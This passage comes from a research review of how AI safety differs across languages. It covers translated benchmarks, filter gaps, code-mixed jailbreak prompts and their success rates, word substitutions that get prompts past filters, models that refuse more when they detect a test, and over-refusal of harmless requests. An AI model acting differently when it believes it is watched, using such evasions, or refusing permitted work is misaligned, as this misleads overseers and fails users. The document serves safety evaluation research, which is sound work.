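SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. It also dropped the category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed too much.

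### How often the meaning changes

Estimates of how often translation introduces errors vary widely. LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test, found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, those rates fell to 12% and 3%.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) got much better results with newer models. They translated seven English sets into 11 languages, including 370 real conversations from WildChat. In the WildChat and WildJailbreak parts, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed automatic checks at first, and repairs fixed all but four. A further check across all seven sets found 274 texts that had passed but were still in English. Another model rated 99.6% of the translations as preserving the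 meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues warn that such judges are lenient, and no bilingual person has confirmed the figure.

They also used that model to label each prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless in translation. This overstates how often translation changes the label, because the model also mislabels many English prompts. Its labels matched the originals for 88.7% of the English prompts and for 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. The drop in agreement, at most 3.5 points, is a better guide. On a set the size of MultiJail, that would be about 11 prompts.

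Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.725 between toxicity scores before and after translation. They took this as a sign that a small amount of translated data does little harm. But the original scores explain only about half of the variation in the translated ones (0.725² = 0.53). Some of the remaining variation may come from the scoring tool, which does not score all languages alike.

These errors can make a model look safer in a language than it is, because a softened request gets a harmless answer. They can also make it look less safe, because the model may not recognize a garbled request as harmful even if it would have recognized the original.

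### The case for translation

Despite all these faults, translation has the big advantage of keeping the request the same. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests in English and 85 of the same 100 in Thai, the topics cannot explain the difference. If the Thai prompts were written separately, the difference might arise because they were harder.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the language. Mustafa and Wu cite tests of ChatGPT on three sets of Chinese prompts. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that it answers with harmful content, was 1.6% on one set, 3.1% on another and 53% on FLAMES, whose prompts are built around Chinese values. Someone who compared an English set with only one of these could conclude that ChatGPT was safe in Chinese or very dangerous, depending on the set.

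A translated test does not isolate the language completely, because each difference has two parts:

measured gap = effect of the language + effect of the translation

One way to separate them would be to translate the Thai prompts back into English and test those too. Suppose the model refuses 92 of the 100 retranslated prompts. Translation then accounts for up to about three of the ten points, and probably less, since these prompts were translated twice. Al Sahili and colleagues translated some of their prompts back, but only to compare the wording. The method can't detect a loss that occurs only in Thai, such as stiff phrasing that becomes ordinary English when translated back.

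### Choosing prompts for a question

Only real requests can show how common a kind of harm is, or how a model handles the mixture of topics, spelling and slang that people type. They are a poor way to compare languages, because Russian and English users ask for different things. A model could do worse on the Russian messages in WildChat just because they contain more of the kinds of requests it handles badly.

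Locally written prompts can reveal harms that nobody thought of in English, but they can't show how often people ask for them. Their content also depends on who wrote them and what instructions the writers were given. About two thirds of AraSafe's contributors come from Egypt, so it may be of little use for Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic. De Wynter and colleagues banned swearing from their hand-written prompts, and a list of known toxic words caught fewer of these than of the translated ones. The hand-written prompts are therefore a good test of whether a filter can use context, but they don't represent how people swear.

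Localized prompts test whether a model recognizes a familiar harm in local terms, but each change makes the comparison with English less exact. Professional and machine translations can both be compared with English prompts, but they cover only requests that someone thought of in English. Professional translators make fewer errors but cost more. Those who worked on RTP-LX earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour.

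Translating non-English prompts into English would combine some of these strengths. *SEA-SafeguardBench* pairs each of its samples with an English version, so researchers can compare languages on prompts that native speakers wrote for Southeast Asia. Researchers could do the same with real requests. Al Sahili and colleagues translated English WildChat conversations into Russian and Chinese, although WildChat already contains hundreds of thousands of turns that people wrote in those languages. Translating a sample of these into English would allow the same comparison on requests that Russian and Chinese speakers actually made.

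## Whether models are less safe on real non-English requests

No published study seems to have translated real non-English requests from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M into English and compared how a model answers the two versions. The closest evidence comes from test prompts that researchers translated from English into other languages. In those tests, some models give harmful answers more often in other languages, some show little difference, and a few give them more often in English.

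### Three kinds of gap

The safety gap is the difference between English and another language in how a system handles comparable requests. It has three parts:

harmful compliance gap = share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer in the language − the same share in English

wrongful refusal gap = share of harmless requests that the model refuses in the language − the same share in English

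missed detection gap = share of harmful messages that the moderation classifier misses in the language − the same share in English

A positive number means that the model serves speakers of the other language worse. The three parts can have different signs. A model that refused every request in Hindi would be useless to Hindi speakers, but it would have a negative harmful compliance gap along with a large positive wrongful refusal gap.

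Even if a model is equally safe in every language, a product built on it can be less safe in languages other than English because its filter misses more harmful requests in them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in every language, and a filter blocks everything it flags. If the filter catches 70% of harmful requests in English and 50% in other languages, as one of the filter tests above implies, 3% of harmful English requests would get a harmful answer, compared with 5% of those in other languages. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, which they probably don't.

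*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) likewise reports separately on how well safeguards work, how good the refusals are and how reliable the evaluators are. This report from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers a joint test by participants from several governments.

### Why refusal rates in a log mislead

Comparing how often the chatbots in the logs refuse flagged messages in each language would reveal little about the models, mainly because users of different languages ask for different things. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for malware and 30% of requests for sexual roleplay, whatever the language. If English requests are split evenly between the two, the model refuses 60% of them. If 80% of Russian requests are for roleplay and the rest for malware, it refuses only 42% of them and looks much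 less safe in Russian, even though it treats both languages the same.

Speakers of different languages also used different models at different times. Most of WildChat's later conversations are with GPT-4o, while nearly half of LMSYS-Chat-1M is with Vicuna, which had barely any safety training. If a language's speakers arrived late or mostly used one site, its refusal rates will reflect the mix of models they used.

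The classifier that selects the messages can also bias the comparison between languages. If it catches both blatant and subtle harmful requests in English but only the most blatant ones in Ukrainian, the flagged Ukrainian messages will be easier for a model to recognize and refuse. The model's refusal rate in Ukrainian would then look high because the classifier is weak in Ukrainian.

### A fairer comparison

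A better design starts from the real request and changes only its language. A researcher would draw a sample of Russian requests from a log, including some that no classifier flagged, and have bilingual people translate them into English, keeping the slang. The researcher would then send each request in both languages, with any earlier conversation, to the same version of the same model several times, because chatbots vary their answers. A model that gives a harmful answer in one of every ten attempts will look safe in 90% of single trials, and five attempts would produce at least one harmful answer only 41% of the time. People who speak both languages would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

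Only the requests with different outcomes in the two languages affect the measured gap. Suppose that for 500 requests, judged on one answer each, the model gives a harmful answer in both languages for 40, only in Russian for 30 and only in English for 15. The gap is then:

(30 − 15) ÷ 500 = 3 percentage points

The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so the model is probably a little less safe in Russian. If the English and Russian requests were unrelated, the same rates of 14% and 11% would give a margin of 4.1 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

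This design keeps the Russian request exactly as the user wrote it, which a test translated from English cannot do. The English version is still a translation, and a model may be more or less likely to refuse a stiff translation than what an English speaker would have typed.

Al Sahili and colleagues come closest to this design with 370 WildChat conversations, but they translated these from English into other languages. The other studies below use requests written for tests.

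### English, translated and localized prompts on open models

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) tested eight open models on English, translated and localized prompts. The prompts were based on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English red-team set. A language model replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. It then translated the rest and filled the blanks with generic harmful terms, local ones such as an extremist group from the region, or innocent ones. The innocent version shows whether a model refuses a sentence just because of its structure.

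These are the results over 60 languages. The first three columns are attack success rates:

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
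| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo appeared perfectly safe in English but gave harmful answers in other languages, while Llama gave harmful answers most often in English. On a second set, made from 500 WildGuardMix prompts in 44 languages, Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.8% in English to 10.7% in translation, and Gemma's rose from 0.8% to 3.2%. Llama again did worst in English.

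Factors other than language may explain part of each difference. The first column covers the original English prompts, while the translated prompts also have new words in their blanks and include paraphrased versions. On the WildGuardMix prompts, paraphrasing alone raised the attack success rate by up to 3.7 points. The averages also give all 60 languages equal weight, so a model could do well in every widely spoken language and still have a high average.

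In a paired comparison, the localized prompts lowered the attack success rate for five of seven leading models on the HarmBench prompts and six of seven on the others. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the terms in the blanks, local and generic terms produced harmful answers at about the same rate, but often to different requests. Of the failures that occurred with only one version, about 45% occurred with the local terms. A translated test could therefore give roughly the right overall failure rate for a model but miss many of the requests it fails on.

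GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, refused almost everything harmful but also 31.8% of the harmless requests, and 45.1% of those in the second set. Qwen3.5-27B was as safe on the HarmBench prompts and refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones, though it refused 17.0% in the second set. These refusal rates for harmless requests are probably too high, because native or fluent speakers of 11 languages who checked samples agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. All the prompts in GPT-OSS's 31.8% could be ones those raters would not call harmless, but that is very unlikely. The table doesn't show whether wrongful refusals are more common in other languages than in English, because it has no separate figure for harmless English requests.

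Neuwinger and colleagues then trained smaller models on their prompts. On the translated HarmBench prompts, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, cut those refusals to 5.3% with little loss of safety. After the same two rounds, Olmo 3 7B refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%. Training improved results in languages outside the training data almost as much as in those it included. Developers can evidently close much of this gap cheaply, but a team that measured only harmful answers would miss any rise in refusals of harmless requests.

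### Requests and web pages in different languages

A chatbot that can open web pages can refuse a request either before it opens a page or before it answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a page that would help with it. They changed the language of the request, the page and the answer separately.

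On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages. The largest increases were in languages with little text online, but the four commercial models also did worse in Chinese and Hindi. Multiplying how often each model opened the page by how often it then gave a harmful answer yields the share of requests that ended in harm:

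| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 21% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 43% |
| Average | 18% | 30% | 28% |

For three of the four models, harm was close to or more than twice as common in Chinese as in English. Most of the increase came from the second step, answering. Claude Sonnet 4 opened slightly fewer pages in Chinese than in English, but its answers were harmful 48.5% of the time in Chinese and 21.4% in English.

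The language a model writes in seems to affect how safely it responds, as does the language it reads. Telling the model to answer in the page's language made a consistent difference, while translating only the page did not. With the request still in English, this instruction raised harmful answers from the commercial models by 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi pages. Across all four page languages tested, about half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model was told to answer in English.

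The test is severe because Nawal and colleagues chose pages that directly assist with the harm, and few real users supply links to such pages. The four commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The team couldn't find suitable native speakers, so language models translated the requests and other models checked the translations. Still, the study shows large gaps in two of the world's most widely spoken languages, in models that millions of people used.

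### Refusing and failing

Once they had opened the page, the four small models in the study (3 to 14 billion parameters) gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 58.4% in Chinese and Hindi. Nawal and colleagues had another model sort the harmless answers into real refusals and failures, such as generic text, misunderstandings or complaints about the language. Real refusals made up 70.1% of the small models' harmless answers in English but only 47.9% in Hindi, where nearly all the rest were failures. For the commercial models, the share was 90.9% in English and 92.2% in Hindi.

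Al Sahili and colleagues saw the same thing with long roleplay prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic red-team set. In Bengali, refusals rose by 27.8 points for one small model and 41.1 for another. The answers that were not refusals were also less harmful outside English, scoring 51 and 55 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 73 in English for both models. They conclude that the models follow long roleplay less competently in other languages. They also cut every answer off at 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Many non-English scripts need more tokens for the same text, so non-English answers were more often incomplete, which would lower their scores further.

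A weak model can therefore look safe in Hindi because its Hindi is poor. If its developer improves its Hindi without changing its safety training, harmful answers could become more common. In Nawal and colleagues' test, the commercial models, which understand Hindi well, gave harmful answers more often outside English, while the small models gave them less often. This fits the explanation, but the two groups also differ in training and filtering, so language skill may not be the whole cause.

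### Models that know they are in a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave more cautiously than they would with a user. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, looked for this effect in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, each with one of five introductions. The plain one told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. The strongest added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

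This announcement raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, bringing the two level. This implies that without the announcement, the models refused about four points fewer harmful requests in the Indian languages. A test that obvious would have missed this gap. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 points in English.

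Subtler hints also increased refusals. The refusal rate was 4.6 points higher when the model read in an introduction that an AI safety team reviews the logs than when it read that the company logs responses to improve the product. The introduction about the safety team did not use the word "test".

Real test prompts are rarely labelled as tests, so these figures don't show how much ordinary safety tests overstate refusals. A harmful request in grammatically perfect Hindi, with no greeting or earlier conversation, could look like a test to a model, while a user's hurried message would not. Nobody has compared the two kinds of message in these languages. Garg and colleagues also translated their harmful prompts from English, so even their plain condition may have looked somewhat like a test. They switched off reasoning mode in the models that had one, and they cite work in English that found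 only a limited effect on behaviour when models mention being tested.

### How far to trust the judges

All these studies used a language model to classify which answers were harmful or which were refusals. If that model makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, it can create or hide a difference in measured safety between languages.

Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language rate 400 answers on the same five-point scale that their judge, GPT-4o, used. The person and the model gave the same rating for 85% of the answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. On a measure that corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, where 1 is perfect, the two agreed at least as well in Chinese (0.75) and Hindi (0.73) as in English (0.72).

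The exact figures allow a rough worst case. Suppose that every disagreement was the judge's mistake and turned a harmless answer into a harmful one or the reverse, with the same error rate for both kinds of answer:

| Truly harmful answers, both languages | Measured in English (85% correct) | Measured in Hindi (78% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% | 23% |

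Errors of this kind cancel out when about half of the answers are harmful, as in Nawal and colleagues' experiment. For a very safe model, they would create a false gap of several points. Most real disagreements are probably smaller, such as a 4 instead of a 5, but the risk of a false gap grows as models improve and real failures become rarer than the judge's mistakes.

The size of a gap can also depend on which model rates the answers. By GPT-4o's ratings, telling the commercial models to answer in the page's language raised the harmful share of their answers from 50.3% to 57.4% across all four page languages. By GPT-5.5's ratings of the same answers, the share rose from 48.7% to 54.1%, an increase about a quarter smaller.

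Garg and colleagues had a native speaker of each Indian language check 320 of the judge's refusal labels. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The checkers could see the judge's labels, which probably increased agreement. Neuwinger and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard as their judge, an open filter that OpenAI tested in languages other than English only on general knowledge. Two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of their main results on 5,000 answers. No native speakers checked the judge's verdicts on the models' answers, so the study's figures for individual languages are less reliable than its broad pattern.

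### What developers report for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The single-message tests span 16 policy areas, and Anthropic reports one figure for all seven languages together:

| | Harmful requests with a harmless answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
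| Through the API, with no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| On claude.ai, with Anthropic's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The average limits how large a gap can be. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and every failure on claude.ai was in a single language, the model would have failed on 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%, of the harmful prompts in that language. The same calculation gives 2.4% for wrongful refusals. Through the API, which developers use to build their own chatbots, there were no wrongful refusals, so there was no gap in them. The gap in harmful compliance could be large, however, because 5.33% of answers failed, and the failure rate would be 37% in one language if all the failures were in it.

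Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they don't measure how often those safeguards miss harmful requests. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but included practical detail. In that section, Anthropic does not say whether users, testers or translators wrote the single-message prompts. For the longer conversations, its policy experts wrote the scenarios and another Claude model played the user. Anthropic released a newer version in November, which it presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

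OpenAI tests on challenging requests that are closer to real use, drawn partly from its own users' traffic and partly from human red-teaming. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer answers to these requests than GPT-5.6 Sol gave. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. Both results cover requests in general, so they don't show whether Russian or Arabic speakers benefited as much as English speakers.

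The results above are the best language-by-language evidence for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmful compliance gap of seven points in Chinese and four in Hindi when it could open web pages. The newer open model Gemma 4 did slightly better on translated prompts than on English ones in one set and slightly worse in the other.

Qin and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 315 prompts of MultiJail in ten languages. Their averages imply an attack success rate of about 10% for English and Chinese combined. The rate was 9.5% in Thai, 10.5% in Vietnamese, 12.7% in Arabic, 13.3% in Korean and 14.0% in Italian. With so few prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The rate was 22.2% in Bengali, which has far more speakers than Italian. A model's safety in a language seems to depend more on how much text and training it had in that language than on how many people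 speak it.

### Has the gap closed, or do the tests miss it?

For a single, direct request in a widely spoken language like French or Russian, the best models are probably almost as safe as they are in English. Under the assumption above, Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai is at most a few points worse in any of its seven languages. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, gave harmful answers to fewer than one in 200 translated prompts across 60 languages.

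The other possible explanation is that translated tests miss the remaining failures. Much of the flagged traffic in the public logs is sexual content, fiction or roleplay, which people often develop over many messages, while most multilingual tests use a single message. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a refusal later in a conversation and was somewhat easier than its predecessor to persuade with framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. They don't report whether this happens more in languages other than English. OpenAI similarly cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

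The web page experiment is the strongest reason to doubt that the gap has closed. Models that could refuse a harmful request in English often failed to refuse it in Chinese when the task involved using a tool and answering in Chinese. Nobody has published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026, so it is unclear whether the problem is gone or developers have fixed only the single-message case.

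Replaying logged requests would help settle this, but the safer the models are, the more requests are needed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in English and 1% in Russian, judged on one answer per request in each language. A researcher would need roughly 800 to 2,300 harmful Russian requests with English translations to make the margin of error smaller than the gap, depending on how many requests get harmful answers in both languages. WildChat should have enough, since about 18,500 of its Russian turns would be flagged at an average flag rate. Most of those would probably be sexual, however, and there may be too few requests about fraud or weapons to measure the gap where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

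## Mixing languages as ordinary habit and as attack

Almost all the tests described so far give a chatbot one language at a time, but people who speak several languages often use more than one in the same conversation. Linguists call this code-switching. The usual term for combining two languages in a single message is code-mixing. Safety researchers use both words for prompts they generate to get past a model's protections, so a paper about code-switching attacks may contain sentences that no bilingual person would write.

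Four habits are easy to confuse:

| Habit | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Switching between messages | A user asks for a soup recipe in English, then asks in Spanish how long the soup keeps |
| Mixing within a message | "¿Me ayudas con mi cover letter?" ("Will you help me with my cover letter?") |
| Borrowing a technical word | "Wie installiere ich das Update?" ("How do I install the update?") |
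| Asking in one language about text in another | A request in Chinese for a dialogue in English |

Software that labels the language of each word may count a German message containing "Update" as mixed, even though the word is in German dictionaries. The same software would miss the last of the four habits, asking for a translation, whenever the request itself is in one language. This matters because translation is the only one of the four with evidence from real traffic that filters fail. Anthropic found that its own classifiers often did not flag requests to translate sexually explicit text.

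### Mixed messages in the public logs

Zhao and colleagues noticed in individual WildChat conversations that users commonly alternate between languages. Both of their examples are harmless. In one, a user asks in Chinese how to write a paper's introduction, and only the word "introduction" is in English, which is close to borrowing a technical word. In the other, a user asks in Chinese for a short English dialogue between a student and a psychologist about stress, covering "what, why and how".

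Zhao and colleagues don't say how many messages are like this, and there seems to be no published count of mixed messages in either public log. WildChat's language labels can't be used to count them, because the software gave each turn a single label. Someone would have to label individual words or read a sample. The labels could be used for a rough count of switches between messages, by checking whether the label changes from one turn to the next. At most 41% of WildChat's conversations could show such a change, because the others have only one turn. The count would include false switches wherever the software mislabelled a short message.

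### Four languages in Curaçao and Aruba

The best evidence on how multilingual people write to chatbots comes from a small experiment in *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026). The participants were students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. The Creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, has only about 250,000 to 350,000 speakers.

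Forty-two students each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and traditions. The chatbot opened both conversations in English. The students could answer in any language, and the chatbot had instructions to reply in the language of their latest message. Eighteen students talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, depending on which model was available in their session.

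The students mostly switched languages between messages. Depending on the model and the topic, between 28% and 67% of them changed language at least once during a conversation. Only 13 of their 479 messages (2.7%) mixed languages, and each of these used just two, although most of the students regularly use three or four. Twelve combined English with another language, and one combined Dutch with Papiamentu.

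English was the main language in both conversations, but the students used Papiamentu and Spanish more when the topic was local culture:

| Average share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish | University life | Food and traditions |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 students | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 group | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 group | 23.9% | 24.5% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the rise in the GPT-5.5 group was statistically significant. The Llama group already used both languages in about a quarter of its messages in the first conversation and barely changed. Bush and colleagues did not assign the models at random, so the students in the two groups may already have had different habits.

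A comparison group of 20 international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao showed a similar effect of topic. English made up 99.0% of their messages about university and 87.1% of those about food and traditions, where some students wrote in Urdu, Punjabi or Spanish. Harmful requests about local people or customs may likewise be in local languages more often than those about malware, but this is a guess, since both conversations in the experiment were about harmless topics.

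The students probably used English more than they would have if the chatbot had greeted them in Papiamentu. But most of them said they use English with AI systems, while 83% said they speak Papiamentu with friends. Students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less. Bush and colleagues suggest that these students have learned to expect better answers in English. They also cite a 2023 study by Choi, Lee and Lee, in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect an assistant to understand.

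The chatbots did not always answer in the language the student used. In one exchange, a student wrote in Papiamentu, the local Creole, and the chatbot answered in Spanish. The student replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" A chat log will therefore contain less language switching than its users' daily lives, especially into languages the chatbot handles badly.

### People copy the chatbot

How much people mix languages also depends on what the chatbot does. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) had Spanish speakers in the United States play a game with a chatbot in which one player describes a route on a map and the other follows it. In the first experiment, the chatbot followed different rules for switching languages between messages. Players switched languages in about 3% of their messages when the chatbot matched the language of their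 last message, and in about 33% when it always answered in the other language.

About 10% of the messages in this experiment mixed the two languages, although nobody had asked the players to. This is well above the 2.7% in Curaçao and Aruba, but the figures are not directly comparable because Geckt and colleagues' software counted a message as mixed if it contained a single word from the other language. Their chatbot also kept changing language in most versions of the game, which probably encouraged the players to mix.

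Linguists distinguish insertion, in which speakers put a word or phrase from one language into a sentence in another, from alternation, in which they switch between longer stretches of each language. Both follow patterns. For example, Spanish-English bilinguals commonly say "el spoon", with the masculine article, even though the Spanish word for "spoon" is feminine. But they almost never say "la fork", with the feminine article, because the Spanish word for "fork" is masculine.

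In a second experiment, Geckt and colleagues made the chatbot insert English nouns into its Spanish. Players produced 17 such insertions when the chatbot used only Spanish, and at least 58 in each of the other versions. When the chatbot wrote phrases like "la fork", players rated their enjoyment at 75 out of 100, compared with 86 for plain Spanish, and found it harder to communicate. Bilingual people evidently notice when mixed language breaks the usual patterns, so randomly mixed test prompts may not resemble what they type.

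### Ten languages in one sentence

Some safety tests mix languages much more heavily than "la fork" does. A red-team set published by Yoo, Yang and Lee in 2025 combines words from up to ten languages in a single prompt. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* that Yoo's team reported 46.7% more successful attacks with these prompts than with the English versions. This is a relative increase, so if 15 of 100 English prompts had worked, about 22 of the mixed ones would have.

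Prompts like these are a fair way to look for weaknesses in a model, but their success rate is weak evidence about bilingual users. The students in Curaçao and Aruba, who speak four languages, never put more than two in a message.

Kumar and colleagues ran moderation classifiers on the same mixed set. The English scores are almost identical to those on MultiJail, the translated set from the filter tests above, so the two sets probably share their prompts. If so, the MultiJail scores show how well each filter handles the same requests when the whole text is in another language. These are the F1 scores:

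| Filter | English | Up to ten languages mixed | Fully translated (MultiJail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (2024 model) | 82.83 | 74.24 | 66.94 |
| Google Moderation | 83.14 | 82.19 | 80.85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.66 | 79.83 | 78.14 |
| MD Judge | 91.21 | 50.00 | 38.47 |
| Perspective API | 53.79 | 32.52 | 45.37 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 version) | 94.10 | 88.55 | 86.44 |

Most of the filters did worse on mixed text than on English, but five of the six did better on it than on full translations. The exception was Perspective, which detects toxic wording. On another set, Aegis, OpenAI's filter scored 73.30 in English, 68.14 on mixed text and 63.82 on translations, and most of the other filters had the same order. For most of these filters, the difficulty seems to come from the non-English words rather than the mixing itself, which should have made mixed text the hardest of the three.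 A mixed prompt may be easier than a full translation because some of it is still in English.

### English paired with one other language

Other researchers build prompts that are closer to ordinary bilingual writing. For *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) generated prompts that mix English with one of ten languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and German. The grammar and about 60% of the words come from the other language, and the remaining words are English.

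They used two test sets. The generic one has 814 prompts about widely recognized harms, such as extremism and violence. The local one has about 30 prompts for each of ten cultures, on subjects such as caste discrimination in Hindi-speaking regions. Three small open models gave harmful answers to these shares of the prompts, averaged over the ten languages:

| Model | Generic, English | Generic, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
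|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The increases on the generic set range from 21 to 58 points. On the local set they are smaller, from 9 to 32 points, partly because two of the models already gave harmful answers to about three quarters of the local prompts in English. Switching from generic to local prompts in English raised Llama's rate by 47 points, more than the 21 points from mixing languages in the generic prompts. A developer who tested Llama only on mixed versions of generic prompts would have missed this larger weakness. Figures for individual cultures are much less certain, because a rate of 70% on 30 prompts has a margin of error of about 16 points.

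Mixing alone probably did not cause these increases. The Hindi and Bengali examples in the paper are in Latin letters, so those prompts also changed script. But the increases were also large for German and Spanish prompts, so script cannot be the whole explanation. In the cases that Banerjee and colleagues analysed, both the questions and the answers changed from English to mixed text, and the web page experiment in the previous section showed that the language of the answer can affect safety by itself. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was harmful, and it may judge mixed answers differently from English ones.

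Banerjee and colleagues also tried translating just a few words of each English question, with Mistral as the example. Fully mixed Bengali prompts succeeded 64% of the time. Translating only the most toxic word lowered this to 28%, and translating the two most toxic lowered it to 18%. When they translated less toxic words instead, the average success rate across the ten languages was about 65%, compared with 72% for full mixing. The effect therefore doesn't depend only on how many words are in another language.

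The three models are small, and much safer ones exist. The results show that a model can refuse a request in English and answer the same request when it is written in mixed language, but the rates do not apply to the chatbots most people use now.

### Prompts that people mixed themselves

Participants wrote the mixed-language prompts in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) themselves. A team led by Google DeepMind worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Participants tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, using whatever language they preferred, and submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. The prompts are not naturally occurring, since the participants were testing the models.

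Automatic language identification found that about 20% of the prompts mix languages, but that share may be too high. The software ranked Japanese among the 15 most common languages other than English, which is implausible for these regions. Some of the supposed mixing is probably local names and words for dishes.

Rastogi and colleagues ran two text filters on the mixed prompts, then used Google Translate to put the non-English parts into English and ran the filters again:

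| | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

The second row is their evidence that mixing languages can get prompts past a filter. ShieldGemma passed 39% of the prompts it had flagged in English when they were mixed, and Perspective passed 25%. In one case, replacing "mosque" with "masjid" was enough to change the result.

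But almost as many prompts changed in the other direction. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English versions and 4.90% of the mixed ones, and Perspective flagged 20.93% and 20.63%. Mixing changed which prompts the filters flagged much more than it changed how many they flagged. If the team tested about 4,100 mixed prompts, a fifth of the collection, ShieldGemma would have missed about 87 because of mixing and flagged about 64 because of it. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

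A change of label also doesn't show which label was right. The project encouraged participants to write prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful images, so some flags on the English text may be false alarms. Machine translation can make a word sound harsher or milder than the original.

### Mixing or the amount translated

A mixed prompt differs from an English one in at least two ways, since it contains more than one language and less English. An October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues helps separate the two. They took 190 harmful requests from standard English test sets and divided each into the instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content. They then put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of each request, though a few connecting words always stayed in English.

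Averaging their results by the number of translated parts gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Model | All English | One part translated | Both parts, same language | Both parts, different languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
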